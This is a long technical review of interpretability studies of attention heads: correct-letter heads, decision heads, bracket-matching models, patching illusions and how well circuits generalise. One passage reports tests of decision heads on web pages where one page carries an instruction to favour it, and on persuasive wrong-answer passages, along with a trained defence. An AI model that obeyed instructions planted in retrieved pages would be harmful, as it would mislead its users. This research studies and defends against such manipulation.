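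Along the three directions, L40H62's keys form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. Queries point towards the corner for the correct answer's letter, though their clusters are much less distinct. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the keys stay the same whichever answer is right, while the queries vary with the model's uncertainty. The tetrahedron is somewhat idealised, since the clusters of at least two letters overlap in every correct-letter head.

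This account covers only the choice among the four letters. Subtracting the averages removes whatever makes the head attend to letters rather than other words. The researchers guess that the average query directs attention to the letters, but they did not test the approximation at other positions. The account also treats the four letters alike, so it does not explain an asymmetry between them. When the researchers patched the 45 components one at a time, almost all had a negative total effect on prompts where the right answer was B.

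### Changing the labels and the format

The obvious guess is that the three directions encode a letter's place in the list. Prompts with the labels A to D cannot confirm it, because the second item is always B. A head that recognises the letter B would behave just like one that recognises second place. Lieberum and colleagues therefore changed the prompts and again computed the attention from three directions, leaving the values intact:

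| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P | A third to a half of the loss recovered |
| The digits 1 to 4 | No apparent contribution from the heads |

The result for random letters suggests that the directions encode a mixture of letter identity and list position. Switching to O, E, B and P should do no harm if the directions encoded only list position, and should make them useless in most positions if they encoded only the identities of A, B, C and D.

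The results for digits are harder to interpret. Chinchilla did badly on these prompts, so there was little performance to attribute to the heads. The researchers also had to reword the end of the prompt and accept several forms of each answer. They noticed that the heads gave the digits almost no attention, although the values there seemed intact, so the failure probably lies in the QK circuit.

With unfamiliar labels, the queries and keys point in roughly the same directions as before but are shorter, and this alone can greatly weaken the head's preference for the right letter. When the keys form a regular tetrahedron, a query that points at one corner scores that corner higher than the others by 4/3 times the product of the query and key lengths. Halving both lengths cuts this lead to a quarter. A lead of 4, which gives the right letter 95% of the attention among the four, becomes a lead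 of 1, which gives it 48%, still more than any other letter but less than the other three combined.

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found a pattern consistent with this in models that answer questions about images. It compared sets of option labels and measured, in heads that copy labels, how much more attention the most attended label received than the second. Accuracy was higher for the sets with larger gaps. This is a correlation, and the paper concerns other models, but it suggests that how decisively these heads attend to one label depends on the labels used.

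The low-rank values did not work for other labels either. They encode which token the head should promote, and directions that separate A from B may not separate O from E. The three-direction description of what the head writes therefore applies only to the four original letters.

### The pseudocode

Lieberum and colleagues wrote the head's operation as a short piece of pseudocode, which amounts to this:

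1. Read the item number at each label (keys).
2. Read the number of the correct item at the final position (query).
3. Find the label whose number matches best.
4. Raise the logit of the token at that label (values).

The changed prompts are the most direct evidence against the first step. An "item number" should be the same for the second item whether its label is B, E or 2. In the model, the three keys have similar directions, but the key is shorter for random letters than for B and shorter still for digits. The third step hides this difference because it picks the best match regardless of how strong the match is. The program would therefore work as well on O, E, B and P as on A to D, whereas attention computed from the three directions recovers at most half of the loss on random letters.

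The fourth step is more accurate, as long as "the token at that label" refers to the full values. The compressed version fails on other labels.

The researchers acknowledge most of this. They call the names in the pseudocode correct only "to a first approximation" and expect the details to matter for odd inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C and D. They conclude that code-like descriptions may suit a coarse account of a whole circuit, but that predicting one head's behaviour in detail probably requires the original linear algebra.

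Separating list position from letter identity would require comparisons that vary one and hold the other fixed. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) propose such a method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. For each query, they take one key that matches it in a chosen feature and another that does not, with everything else equal. They average qkᵀ over many examples of each kind, subtract one average from the other and apply SVD to the difference. This finds the directions that respond to the feature, even if they account for little variance.

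Lee and colleagues tested the method on small attention heads they had trained on artificial data with known features. It found the right number of dimensions when the head had room for all the features, but miscounted when features had to share dimensions. The method also requires the researcher to name the feature in advance. Lee and colleagues applied it to other kinds of heads in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, so it is an open question whether it could divide the Chinchilla tetrahedron into "second" and "B".

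### Unfamiliar letters in other models

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, changed the answer labels in prompts to three open models and followed the predictions through the layers using the logit lens. When the labels were random letters such as Q, Z, R and X, two of the models first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D instead. Olmo 7B Instruct switched to the right letters only at layer 29, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B at layer 23. This did not happen with the digits 1 to 4.

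Activation patching on Olmo gave similar results. With the usual labels, the choice depended mainly on layer 24, and within that layer on a single attention head. With random letters, patching decisively promoted the new letter only from layer 29 onward. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may carry the position of the correct option and layer 29 may carry the token at that position.

In these models too, "second item" and "B" seem closely linked, but a later step corrects the letter. Most of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues screened could also handle digits on a simple colour task, so Chinchilla's trouble with digits is not a general feature of language models.

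### Choosing an option before choosing a letter

In an MMLU prompt, each letter comes before the text of its option. In this kind of transformer, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "B" contains nothing about the text of option B. The correct-letter heads must therefore get information about which option is right from elsewhere. Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to find earlier heads that affect the correct-letter heads' queries. The most important of these, L24H18, attends from the final position to the last words of the right option. They named such heads content gatherers but left open how these heads come to attend to the right option.

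Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found the same two stages in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear classifiers to predict the model's choice from the residual stream, then shuffled the letters while leaving the options in place. At the line break after the last option, in the middle layers, the classifiers could still predict the position of the chosen option but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, in late layers, they could predict the new letter but not the position.

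A second experiment changed the model's behaviour. At the line break that ends each option, Wong and colleagues found a direction that indicates whether the model will choose that option. They swapped the letters of the right option and a wrong one, and moved the "chosen" value along this direction to the wrong option. This restored 87% of the effect on the original letter's logit in Llama and 45% in Qwen.

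One number at the end of each option can therefore strongly influence the answer, at least in Llama. Wong and colleagues warn that testing a single direction may be too restrictive if a model's evaluation of an option occupies several dimensions. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) had already used the same positions to choose answers. It scores each option by the dot product of a head's final query with the head's key at the option's last token, usually a line break, and picks the highest-scoring option.

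### Decision heads in four open models

Sun and colleagues analysed heads that attend to these line breaks in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B. They call these heads decision heads and consider them closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct-letter heads. The rank-three and rank-one accounts therefore describe different functions and can't be compared as approximations of the same head.

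The researchers found the decision heads by studying persuasion, using 489 factual questions, each with nine short passages arguing for a particular wrong answer. On questions it had answered correctly without a passage, Llama gave a wrong answer in 47% of cases when one was added. The researchers patched each head's output from the run without the passage into the run with it, and measured how much the right answer's probability recovered.

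In Llama, L17H24 restored 47.28 percentage points, and the next best head restored 12.00. These figures cover only the 277 clear reversals, in which the model switched to the wrong answer the passage argued for and its chosen answer led by at least 10 points both before and after the switch.

The next test separated where the heads attend from what they write. The researchers restored only the attention to the list of options and left the values as they were in the persuaded run:

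| Decision head | Whole output restored | Attention alone restored | Attention as a share of whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 L17H24 | 47.28 points | 42.10 points | 89% |
| Gemma-3 L29H11 | 65.72 | 56.87 | 87% |
| OLMo-2 L18H19 | 36.42 | 27.05 | 74% |
| Qwen3 L24H29 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 70% |
| Qwen3 L24H31 | 36.10 | 28.16 | 78% |

Persuasion therefore works on these heads mostly by redirecting their attention. The shares are lower in OLMo and Qwen, where changes in the values or in attention to the rest of the prompt seem to matter more.

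### What the decision heads write

L17H24's outputs also form a tetrahedron, with one corner for each option. Three directions account for 84.54% of their variance, and a fourth adds only 1.88%. When an argument succeeds, the output jumps from the right option's corner to the wrong one's, and few outputs fall in between. Restoring the output along only those three directions raised the right answer's probability by 50.41 points, compared with 47.41 points for restoring the whole output in the same run. Restoring the rest of the output without those directions lowered it by 0.36 points.

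The match was less close in Gemma, where the three directions restored 79.96 points and the whole output restored 65.91. The simplified account is right about the kind of effect but exaggerates its size, as with circuits that outperform their model.

Sun and colleagues multiplied W_OV by a projection onto these three output directions to find which parts of the input affect them. The product has a rank of at most three, so at most three input directions can affect this part of the output. Along those input directions, the option tokens already form four clusters before the head acts. W_OV maps the average vector for each option to a vector that closely matches the head's output for that option, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 for L17H24. It matches the head's outputs for the other options much less closely.

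Part of this match is automatic. A head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors W_OV x_j, so when the head attends mostly to one option, its output has to resemble that option's transformed tokens. The more informative finding is that the option tokens already carry a distinct code, which the head can pass on. This is copying in a looser sense than in a one-layer model, because the head copies a code for the option and could pass this test without directly raising the logit of the option's letter.

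### One number for each option

If a decision head copies whichever option it attends to, the remaining question is what determines its attention. The score that the final position T gives to an earlier position j is

score_j = x_Tᵀ W_QK x_j

Sun and colleagues looked for two unit vectors, u for the query side and v for the key side, that let them replace W_QK with a rank-one matrix:

W_QK ≈ u (uᵀ W_QK v) vᵀ

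The expression in brackets is a single number, c. Substituting the approximation into the score gives

score_j ≈ (u · x_T) × c × (v · x_j)

The first factor depends only on the final position and the second is the same for all prompts, so only the third differs between options. On every test prompt, u · x_T was positive, and the researchers chose the signs of u and v to make c positive. The option with the largest v · x_j therefore gets the highest score.

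Suppose the four options have values of 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 along v. If the first two factors multiply to 2, the scores are 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the first option gets 93% of the attention among the four. If they multiply to 1, its share is 69%. The shared factors change how sharply the head attends, but never how the options rank by attention.

A single direction could not do the same for the correct-letter heads if, as Lieberum and colleagues suspect, their keys stay fixed. Along one direction, each letter would have a fixed number, and the query could only multiply all four by the same positive or negative amount, so only the letter with the largest or smallest number could receive the most attention. Decision heads avoid this because v · x_j already depends on the question when x_j reaches the head, so the head can attend most to whichever option has the largest value.

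In the four-term expansion, this corresponds to q̄ · δk_j, in which a constant query matches the key that marks the chosen option. This term carried no useful information in Chinchilla's correct-letter heads. The difference in rank thus reflects whether each head gets its information from the query or from the keys.

It also means that the rank-one account explains little about how the model reaches its decision, because the model compares the options before this head acts. Sun and colleagues traced the marks to earlier heads that read the persuasive passage. They compared original passages with versions that replaced the name of the wrong answer with a phrase such as "a person". In Llama, transferring the outputs of eight earlier heads from the original run to the anonymised one lowered the right answer's probability by 60 percentage points, or 72% of the difference between the two runs.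 In Gemma, the same procedure accounted for only 12% of the difference. Transfers in the opposite direction accounted for 46% in Llama and 63% in Gemma, so how much of the process these heads explain depends on the test.

### How closely one direction matches real attention

The researchers fitted u and v separately for each head and task, using the scores for every token the head could attend to, not the model's answers. They then tested the result on new questions.

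For L17H24 on the factual questions, the approximation's top three tokens overlapped by 75.24% on average with the three the head attended to most. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two attention patterns was 0.0522 bits. Even a divergence this small, on a scale from 0 to 1, can reflect a substantial shift in attention. With only two positions, the real head could put 80% of its attention on the first while the approximation puts 55% there, or the real head could put all of its attention on the first while the approximation moves 10% to the second.

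The approximation is much better at finding the single most attended token. On average, the token it ranked first received only 0.57 percentage points less real attention than the token that received the most. For Gemma's decision head, the average gap was 6.77 points.

The fit may use a slightly wrong objective. It minimises the error in the scores before the softmax without first subtracting their average, so it penalises constant shifts, which don't affect attention. One direction therefore has to reproduce the overall level of the scores as well as the differences that determine attention.

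The formula also leaves out rotary position encoding, which the fitted approximation keeps. With this encoding, c would vary with the distance between the two tokens. In a separate test with the full QK circuit, the option with the most attention stayed the same after the rotation was removed in 98.57% of L17H24's factual prompts, and in 94% to 100% across all heads and tasks. This supports the simpler formula as an account of which option gets the most attention. But on the task with web pages described below, removing the rotation from OLMo's head caused a divergence of 0.0520 bits, more than twice that of its rank-one fit (0.0241). Neither test used the formula exactly as written, with one direction and no rotation.

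### Steering the choice

To test whether v controls the answer, Sun and colleagues removed the corresponding component from all of a head's keys, then added a large amount of it to the key at the line break after one option, the target. They changed only the decision heads' attention from the final position and let later layers respond as usual. They used each option as the target in turn, so an intervention with no effect would score 25%.

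When the researchers changed the keys at a strength of eight standard deviations, Llama chose the target in 55.71% of the factual tests. Changing the values instead left the rate at 25.00%, and random directions gave 24.88%. In the table's second task, the model picks the best of four web pages, one of which contains an instruction to favour it. For Qwen, the researchers steered both heads together.

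| Decision head | Task | Overlap of top three tokens | Divergence (bits) | Target chosen after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 L17H24 | Facts | 75.24% | 0.0522 | 55.71% |
| | Web pages | 82.88% | 0.0468 | 67.23% |
| Gemma-3 L29H11 | Facts | 75.00% | 0.0747 | 75.89% |
| | Web pages | 81.29% | 0.0609 | 61.18% |
| OLMo-2 L18H19 | Facts | 79.81% | 0.0279 | 87.74% |
| | Web pages | 82.93% | 0.0241 | 68.90% |
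| Qwen3 L24H29 | Facts | 77.42% | 0.0533 | 89.52% (both heads) |
| | Web pages | 64.39% | 0.1314 | 71.59% (both heads) |
| Qwen3 L24H31 | Facts | 75.27% | 0.0371 | 89.52% (both heads) |
| | Web pages | 69.70% | 0.0729 | 71.59% (both heads) |

Steering success does not depend consistently on how closely the approximation matches the real attention. The approximation fits Qwen's heads worst on web pages, yet steering worked better there than on Llama's factual questions. The models also differ in other ways, including how much their answers depend on the decision heads. Llama has several other heads that affect the result, which may be why its steering rate is the lowest.

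An approximation can steer well and still misplace attention because steering creates a very large gap between the options' scores. Suppose the chosen option's line break, another option's line break and an unrelated token have real scores of 5, 3 and 4. The head gives them 67%, 9% and 24% of its attention. An approximation that scores the unrelated token at 2 instead gives them 84%, 11% and 4%. It still ranks the chosen option first but misplaces about a fifth of the attention. If steering then adds 6 to the second option's score in both versions, that option gets 98% of the attention in each, and the error nearly disappears.

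The real intervention is similar. If the chosen option always had one value along v and the other three options shared another, the two values would be 2.3 standard deviations apart. Steering puts them eight standard deviations apart. Steering shows that v can control the answer and that the effect is specific to v, since random directions have no effect. The overlap and divergence are better evidence of how much the head's ordinary attention depends on v.

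### Beyond persuasion

Decision heads respond to relevant facts as well as to misleading arguments. Sun and colleagues also tested them on BBQ, whose questions can't be answered until the prompt supplies a further fact. They took each head's output from the prompt with the fact and inserted it into the run without the fact. L17H24 had the strongest effect of Llama's 1,024 heads and changed the answer to the right one in 44.6% of 500 cases. Gemma's head did so in 47.4%. Qwen's two heads did so in only 6.0% and 1.4%, although they ranked first and third in that model. They changed the logits substantially, but rarely enough to overcome Qwen's strong tendency to answer "cannot be determined".

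The heads also do not depend on the wrong answer's name appearing in the argument. Replacing names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, reduced the rate of successful persuasion in Llama from 47% to 34%. When persuasion still worked, the same decision heads had the largest effects in all four models.

As a possible defence, the researchers trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys. It raised Llama's accuracy under persuasion from 53.70% to 75.13% and OLMo's from 48.81% to 90.08%, while preserving at least 95% of the models' answers to the plain questions. The same training applied to random heads in the same layers had almost no effect, which confirms that the keys of the decision heads matter. The result is weaker evidence for the rank-one account, because the correction has two directions of its own, which were learned in training.

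The options in these experiments were always labeled A to D, or A to C on BBQ. Decision heads attend to the ends of the options, so they may be less sensitive to labels than the correct-letter heads, but Sun and colleagues did not test random letters or digits. They also list free-form answers as an open question. With free-form answers, the model has no list of options with a line break after each, and it is not clear which tokens v would have to rank.

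## Bracket-matching heads on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The three directions that described Chinchilla's correct-letter heads worked well on ordinary prompts but much less well when the option labels changed. It is hard to know how far such changes depart from a large language model's training data. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained small models on artificial data, simplified one attention head, and compared the simplified and original models on inputs that differed from the training data in known ways.

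Most of Friedman and colleagues' experiments use strings from Dyck languages, in which all brackets are balanced. The 200,000 training strings contain 20 types of bracket, with at most ten brackets open at once. The models learn to predict the next token. The researchers scored them on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening partners, where guessing among the 20 types would be right 5% of the time.

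A string's structure is its sequence of opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types, so "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure. The main test sets vary the bracket types, the structure or the depth:

| Test set | What differs from training | Accuracy of the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Only the bracket types | 100% |
| New structures | The order of opening and closing brackets | Nearly 100% |
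| Greater depth | More than ten brackets open at once | About 75% |

### How the model finds the latest open bracket

The model has two layers, each with one head and one MLP, and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. It seems to work much like an algorithm that other researchers had designed by hand:

1. The first head attends broadly to the string so far and computes the depth, which is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones.
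2. The first MLP turns the depth into a vector that later components can compare.
3. The second head attends to the latest opening bracket with the same depth as the current position. Its type determines which closing bracket can come next.

In "( [ ] { }", the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1. The final depth is 1, and "(" is the only opening bracket with that depth, so the next closing bracket must be ")".

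In the trained model, the two strongest singular directions of the second head's keys and queries mostly encode depth and position. Vectors for different depths point in different directions, and vectors for later positions are longer, which favours the latest of several brackets at the same depth. The third direction separates odd depths from even ones.

Friedman and colleagues applied their three simplifications (a few singular directions, cluster centres and one-hot attention) to this head and left the rest of the model unchanged. They computed the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings; one-hot attention doesn't need to be fitted to data.

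### Good agreement that does not carry over

With only four of the 32 directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, it often disagreed with the original, which was almost always correct. Clustering produced a similar gap. Anyone who tested only on familiar structures would have concluded that four directions were enough and underestimated how well the original model generalises.

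The errors on short strings with new structures suggest a reason. The simplified head tended to attend too far back, by an even number of positions. The strongest directions separate odd from even depths well but distinguish depth 3 from depth 5 less well. Separating odd from even depths seems to be enough for most familiar strings. Some clusters also mix depths that are two levels apart.

Friedman and colleagues also compared the original model with a simplified version that kept eight SVD directions. Up to depth ten, when either model made a mistake, its head had often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, the original still did well but the simplified version did poorly. The keys for deeper brackets roughly continue the pattern of the shallower ones but lie closer together. The original may distinguish them using other directions, which the SVD discards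 because they hardly vary in strings of depth ten or less.

One-hot attention fails in the opposite way. It matched the original closely on new structures but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper strings. At these depths, the real head often still attends most to the right bracket, but its attention to other brackets increases. Suppose it gives 40% to the correct "(" and 30% to each of two occurrences of "[". The two wrong brackets together then contribute more to the output than the right one, and the model may predict "]". One-hot attention gives "(" a weight of 1, which removes the error. In these cases, "it attends most to the latest open bracket" is a true description of the head, but it leads to a wrong prediction of the model's output.

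Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the directions or clusters to deeper strings could reduce the gap, but a feature that matters for generalisation can still account for too little variance to be among the directions kept. This approach also requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance, which researchers may not have.

### Completing computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger models that predict the next character of a program. The models have four layers with four heads each, and the keys and queries have 64 dimensions. The researchers trained them on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. They then simplified one head at a time and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same, among the characters that the original model predicted correctly.

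Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. It did not differ clearly between ordinary Java functions and more deeply nested ones. This may be because brackets in real code come with other clues, such as the kind of statement they belong to, so the model depends less on exact matching.

The gap between languages was largest for names that had already appeared in the function, and was also large for closing brackets. It was smaller for spaces and for Java keywords such as "return", which the model can often predict from nearby characters. In one model, keeping only 16 directions of a single head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in another language. That head's attention resembles an induction head's, so its weaker directions seem to matter for copying, and more so in languages the model has not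 seen.

These models are small, and the gap does not appear everywhere. On a task where the model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the simplified heads showed no clear gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and only a small one when the sequences were longer than in training. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one head at a time, so they did not measure how such errors add up across a circuit.

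### From attention patterns to behaviour

A head's attention on familiar strings might still help predict what the whole model does on unfamiliar ones, even without a faithful replacement for the head. But caution is warranted because Wen et al. (2023) showed in *Transformers Are Uninterpretable with Myopic Methods* that one layer's attention pattern in a bracket model can be almost random while the network still does its task. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* using 270 small models that classify strings of a single bracket type.

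In training, every string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. A string such as "))((" distinguishes the two rules, because it has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested.

Some heads consistently separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the attention patterns predicted behaviour. But the patterns were a poor guide to how the models applied the rule. When Li and colleagues replaced all attention with uniform attention, models with one type of such head became less accurate on the new strings, while models with the other type became more accurate.

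The heads' own behaviour could also change. One type, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, attends to positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far if they also do at the last bracket, and to the other positions if they don't. All the new strings end with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so by this description the head should attend to the other positions. A quarter of the sign-matching heads consistently did the opposite.

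Ablation on familiar strings would not have revealed how much the attention patterns mattered. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on these strings by only 0.6% on average, and the change in a model's accuracy on them correlated only weakly (0.24) with the change on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms may compensate on familiar strings but fail on new ones.

### Patching a direction the model does not normally use

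A low-dimensional account can also mislead on familiar inputs. Researchers often test whether a direction carries some piece of information by patching only that direction. They take its value from another prompt and leave the rest of the vector unchanged:

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Here h is the original vector, h′ is the vector from the other prompt, and v is a direction of length 1. If the output changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the model normally uses v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that this can be wrong when v combines two directions:

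- A **disconnected** direction differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model reads it.
- A **dormant** direction would affect the output if it changed, but it hardly varies on normal inputs.

Patching either the disconnected part or the dormant part alone has no effect. The prompts differ along the disconnected part, so when v is a mixture of the two parts, the patch adds some of that difference along the dormant part.

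Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, so the signal passes through the third.

Suppose the network runs on 1 and the patch comes from a run on 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as expected. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0), which leaves the third unit unchanged and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1, also 5, but this patch works through the second unit, which is always zero when the network runs normally.

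Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. DAS trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the desired way. They searched the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer.

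| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
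| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A reduction of 100% leaves the model with no average preference between the names. The learned MLP direction seems to have a substantial effect, but most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The MLP has many disconnected directions because its 3,072 hidden units write to only 768 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

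They recommend patching the residual stream and checking which components write to and read from the direction. Everything earlier layers contribute at a position must pass through the residual stream. Directions chosen for their variance, like those in the Chinchilla heads, should be less prone to this problem than directions trained to change the output. In the copying network, all the variation lies along (1, 0, 1), so SVD would select that direction, and patching it replaces the whole vector.

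### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". Their main objection is that a good direction can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. In the copying network, the output depends only on the hidden vector's component along (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

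The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction leaves 40% of its effect, so in this network the test favours the wrong direction. The result changes if one rescales the connected part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code. Both directions then become (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along this vector gives the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but here it removes the loss. With or without rescaling, the test cannot identify the right direction in a network with a single output. This is weaker evidence about GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions and the two learned directions gave very different results.

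Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction shows anything, since it switched only 4.2% of the answers. The logit measure can make small changes look large. If the probability of the right name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference would shrink by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper. They point out that the model's logit difference is normally around 3.5, and that several components often carry the same signal, so three components with effects of this size would be enough to reverse the answer.

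A second experiment, on recalling facts, is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might only encode "give the other answer" and would probably not work for other facts.

The two groups partly agree. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction in their copying network is artificial, since rotating the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the normal one. Both groups also find information about the names' position in the residual stream and hardly any in the MLP. They disagree over whether a direction that has an effect only when someone patches it belongs in an account of the model. The MLP direction does not belong in a description of what the model does on ordinary text, because replacing all the MLP's values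 with those from the other prompt does not produce the effect.

Even the residual-stream direction may not be a perfect case. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching it changes the output more than patching the whole vector does. The paper also warns that checking the patch's size would not reveal the problem, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the difference between the two original vectors. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce internal states unlike those of normal runs, and that some of these are harmless while others activate hidden pathways. To tell them apart, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds pathways that don't affect a model's normal outputs on the test prompts, so that researchers know which interventions should count as misleading.

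### Should an account cover all inputs or a few?

Researchers disagree about whether to study heads on narrow sets of inputs. Critics mainly want to know whether a model will be safe in unusual situations, so they worry more about an explanation that is wrong outside the narrow set than about one that is incomplete on all inputs. One researcher at Anthropic described a casual early study of how language models do arithmetic. Components showed clear patterns when studied only on arithmetic prompts, but on general text they were often mainly doing other things. Such critics may prefer to train a small model on the narrow task and study it on all its training data, which leaves less room for hidden functions.

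Defenders of narrow studies reply that a complete description of a head could be too complicated to use, and that researchers can use the data to identify which parts of it matter. Some questions are also narrow, such as why a model behaves strangely on one kind of prompt. They add that familiar labels have the same limitation, since "induction head" describes only what a head does on text with repetitions. The Anthropic researcher answered that most induction heads seem to mainly perform induction across ordinary text, but acknowledged that this impression came from informal inspection.

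Friedman and colleagues' results cast doubt on the idea that small models avoid the problem. Their bracket models learned only one task, and the directions came from the training data, yet the simplified head still failed on new structures. A critic could attribute this failure to discarding directions and argue that an account using the full weights might have remained accurate, but such an account would be much harder to read.

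Studies of larger models have mostly measured how well whole circuits carry over between kinds of prompt. Besides the two name orders in the indirect object task, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared other variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table counts pairs of variants by whether each one's circuit worked on the other:

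| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which item is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A circuit counted as failing whenever its shortfall exceeded the sampling noise, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. Circuits for repeated sequences always worked across the variants tested, which supports the view that induction is a fairly general mechanism, though there were only three variants.

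Using a broader set of prompts does not necessarily produce a more general explanation. In Llama, a circuit found on a mixture of addition and box questions scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on each task alone hardly worked on the other task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to both single-task circuits, while 70% belonged to just one. The mixed circuit had mostly joined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its high scores.

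There is also evidence on the other side. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that new circuits found for variants of the indirect object task reused every component of the original circuit and only added connections from extra tokens. However, the original circuit also worked on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail, which suggests that the components were right but the description of what they do was incomplete. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that internal features with a causal role in a task were the most reliable predictors of whether a model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs.

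None of these studies repeats Friedman and colleagues' test on single heads in a large model. Such a test could be run, since *Loki* (2024) found that the keys of 11 models, the largest with at least 70 billion parameters, occupy fewer dimensions than the head size allows. But *Loki* measured this by variance on three collections of English text, so it does not show whether the remaining dimensions matter on other inputs. The closest worst-case measurement is in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searched for inputs on which simplified replacements for GPT-2's MLPs and residual stream, rather than its attention heads, differ most from the original. It found substantial errors in every layer, and the replacements were less faithful in later layers.

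## Attention patterns replaced by short programs

Each of the accounts so far describes one kind of head. Hayes and colleagues tried to describe every attention head in a model, using short Python programs that predict where each head attends. They applied the method to GPT-2 Small (144 heads), TinyLlama-1.1B (704 heads) and Llama-3.2-3B (672 heads). They also tried it on BERT, an older model in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

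### Writing the programs

The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and record each head's attention patterns.
2. Give a language model (Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o) a summary of one head's patterns, with examples of strong, moderate and weak attention from several sentences.
3. Ask it for a Python function that takes only the text and returns a full attention matrix. Each row must sum to one, and in models like GPT-2 no token may attend to a later one.
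4. Score the programs by how well they predict the real patterns, and refine them once.
5. Pool the programs written for all the heads, fewer than 1,000 in total, and give each head the one that fits it best on new texts.

A program may put all the attention on the previous token, or it may call spaCy, a language-processing library with its own trained parser, to find the verb that a noun belongs to. The head has no such parser, so a program can find the right token using a different computation. As with the idealised attention patterns for induction heads, a good fit is evidence of where the head attends but not of how it computes that pattern.

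### Intersection-over-union

The score compares the real attention matrix A with the program's matrix B, entry by entry:

IoU = Σ min(A_ij, B_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, B_ij)

IoU stands for intersection-over-union. It is 1 if the matrices are identical and 0 if they never put attention in the same place. Suppose the text is "The cat sat" and the program puts all attention on the first token. Leaving out the row for "The", which can only attend to itself, there are two rows to compare:

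| Current token | Attention pattern | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | Real | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| | Program | 1 | 0 | – |
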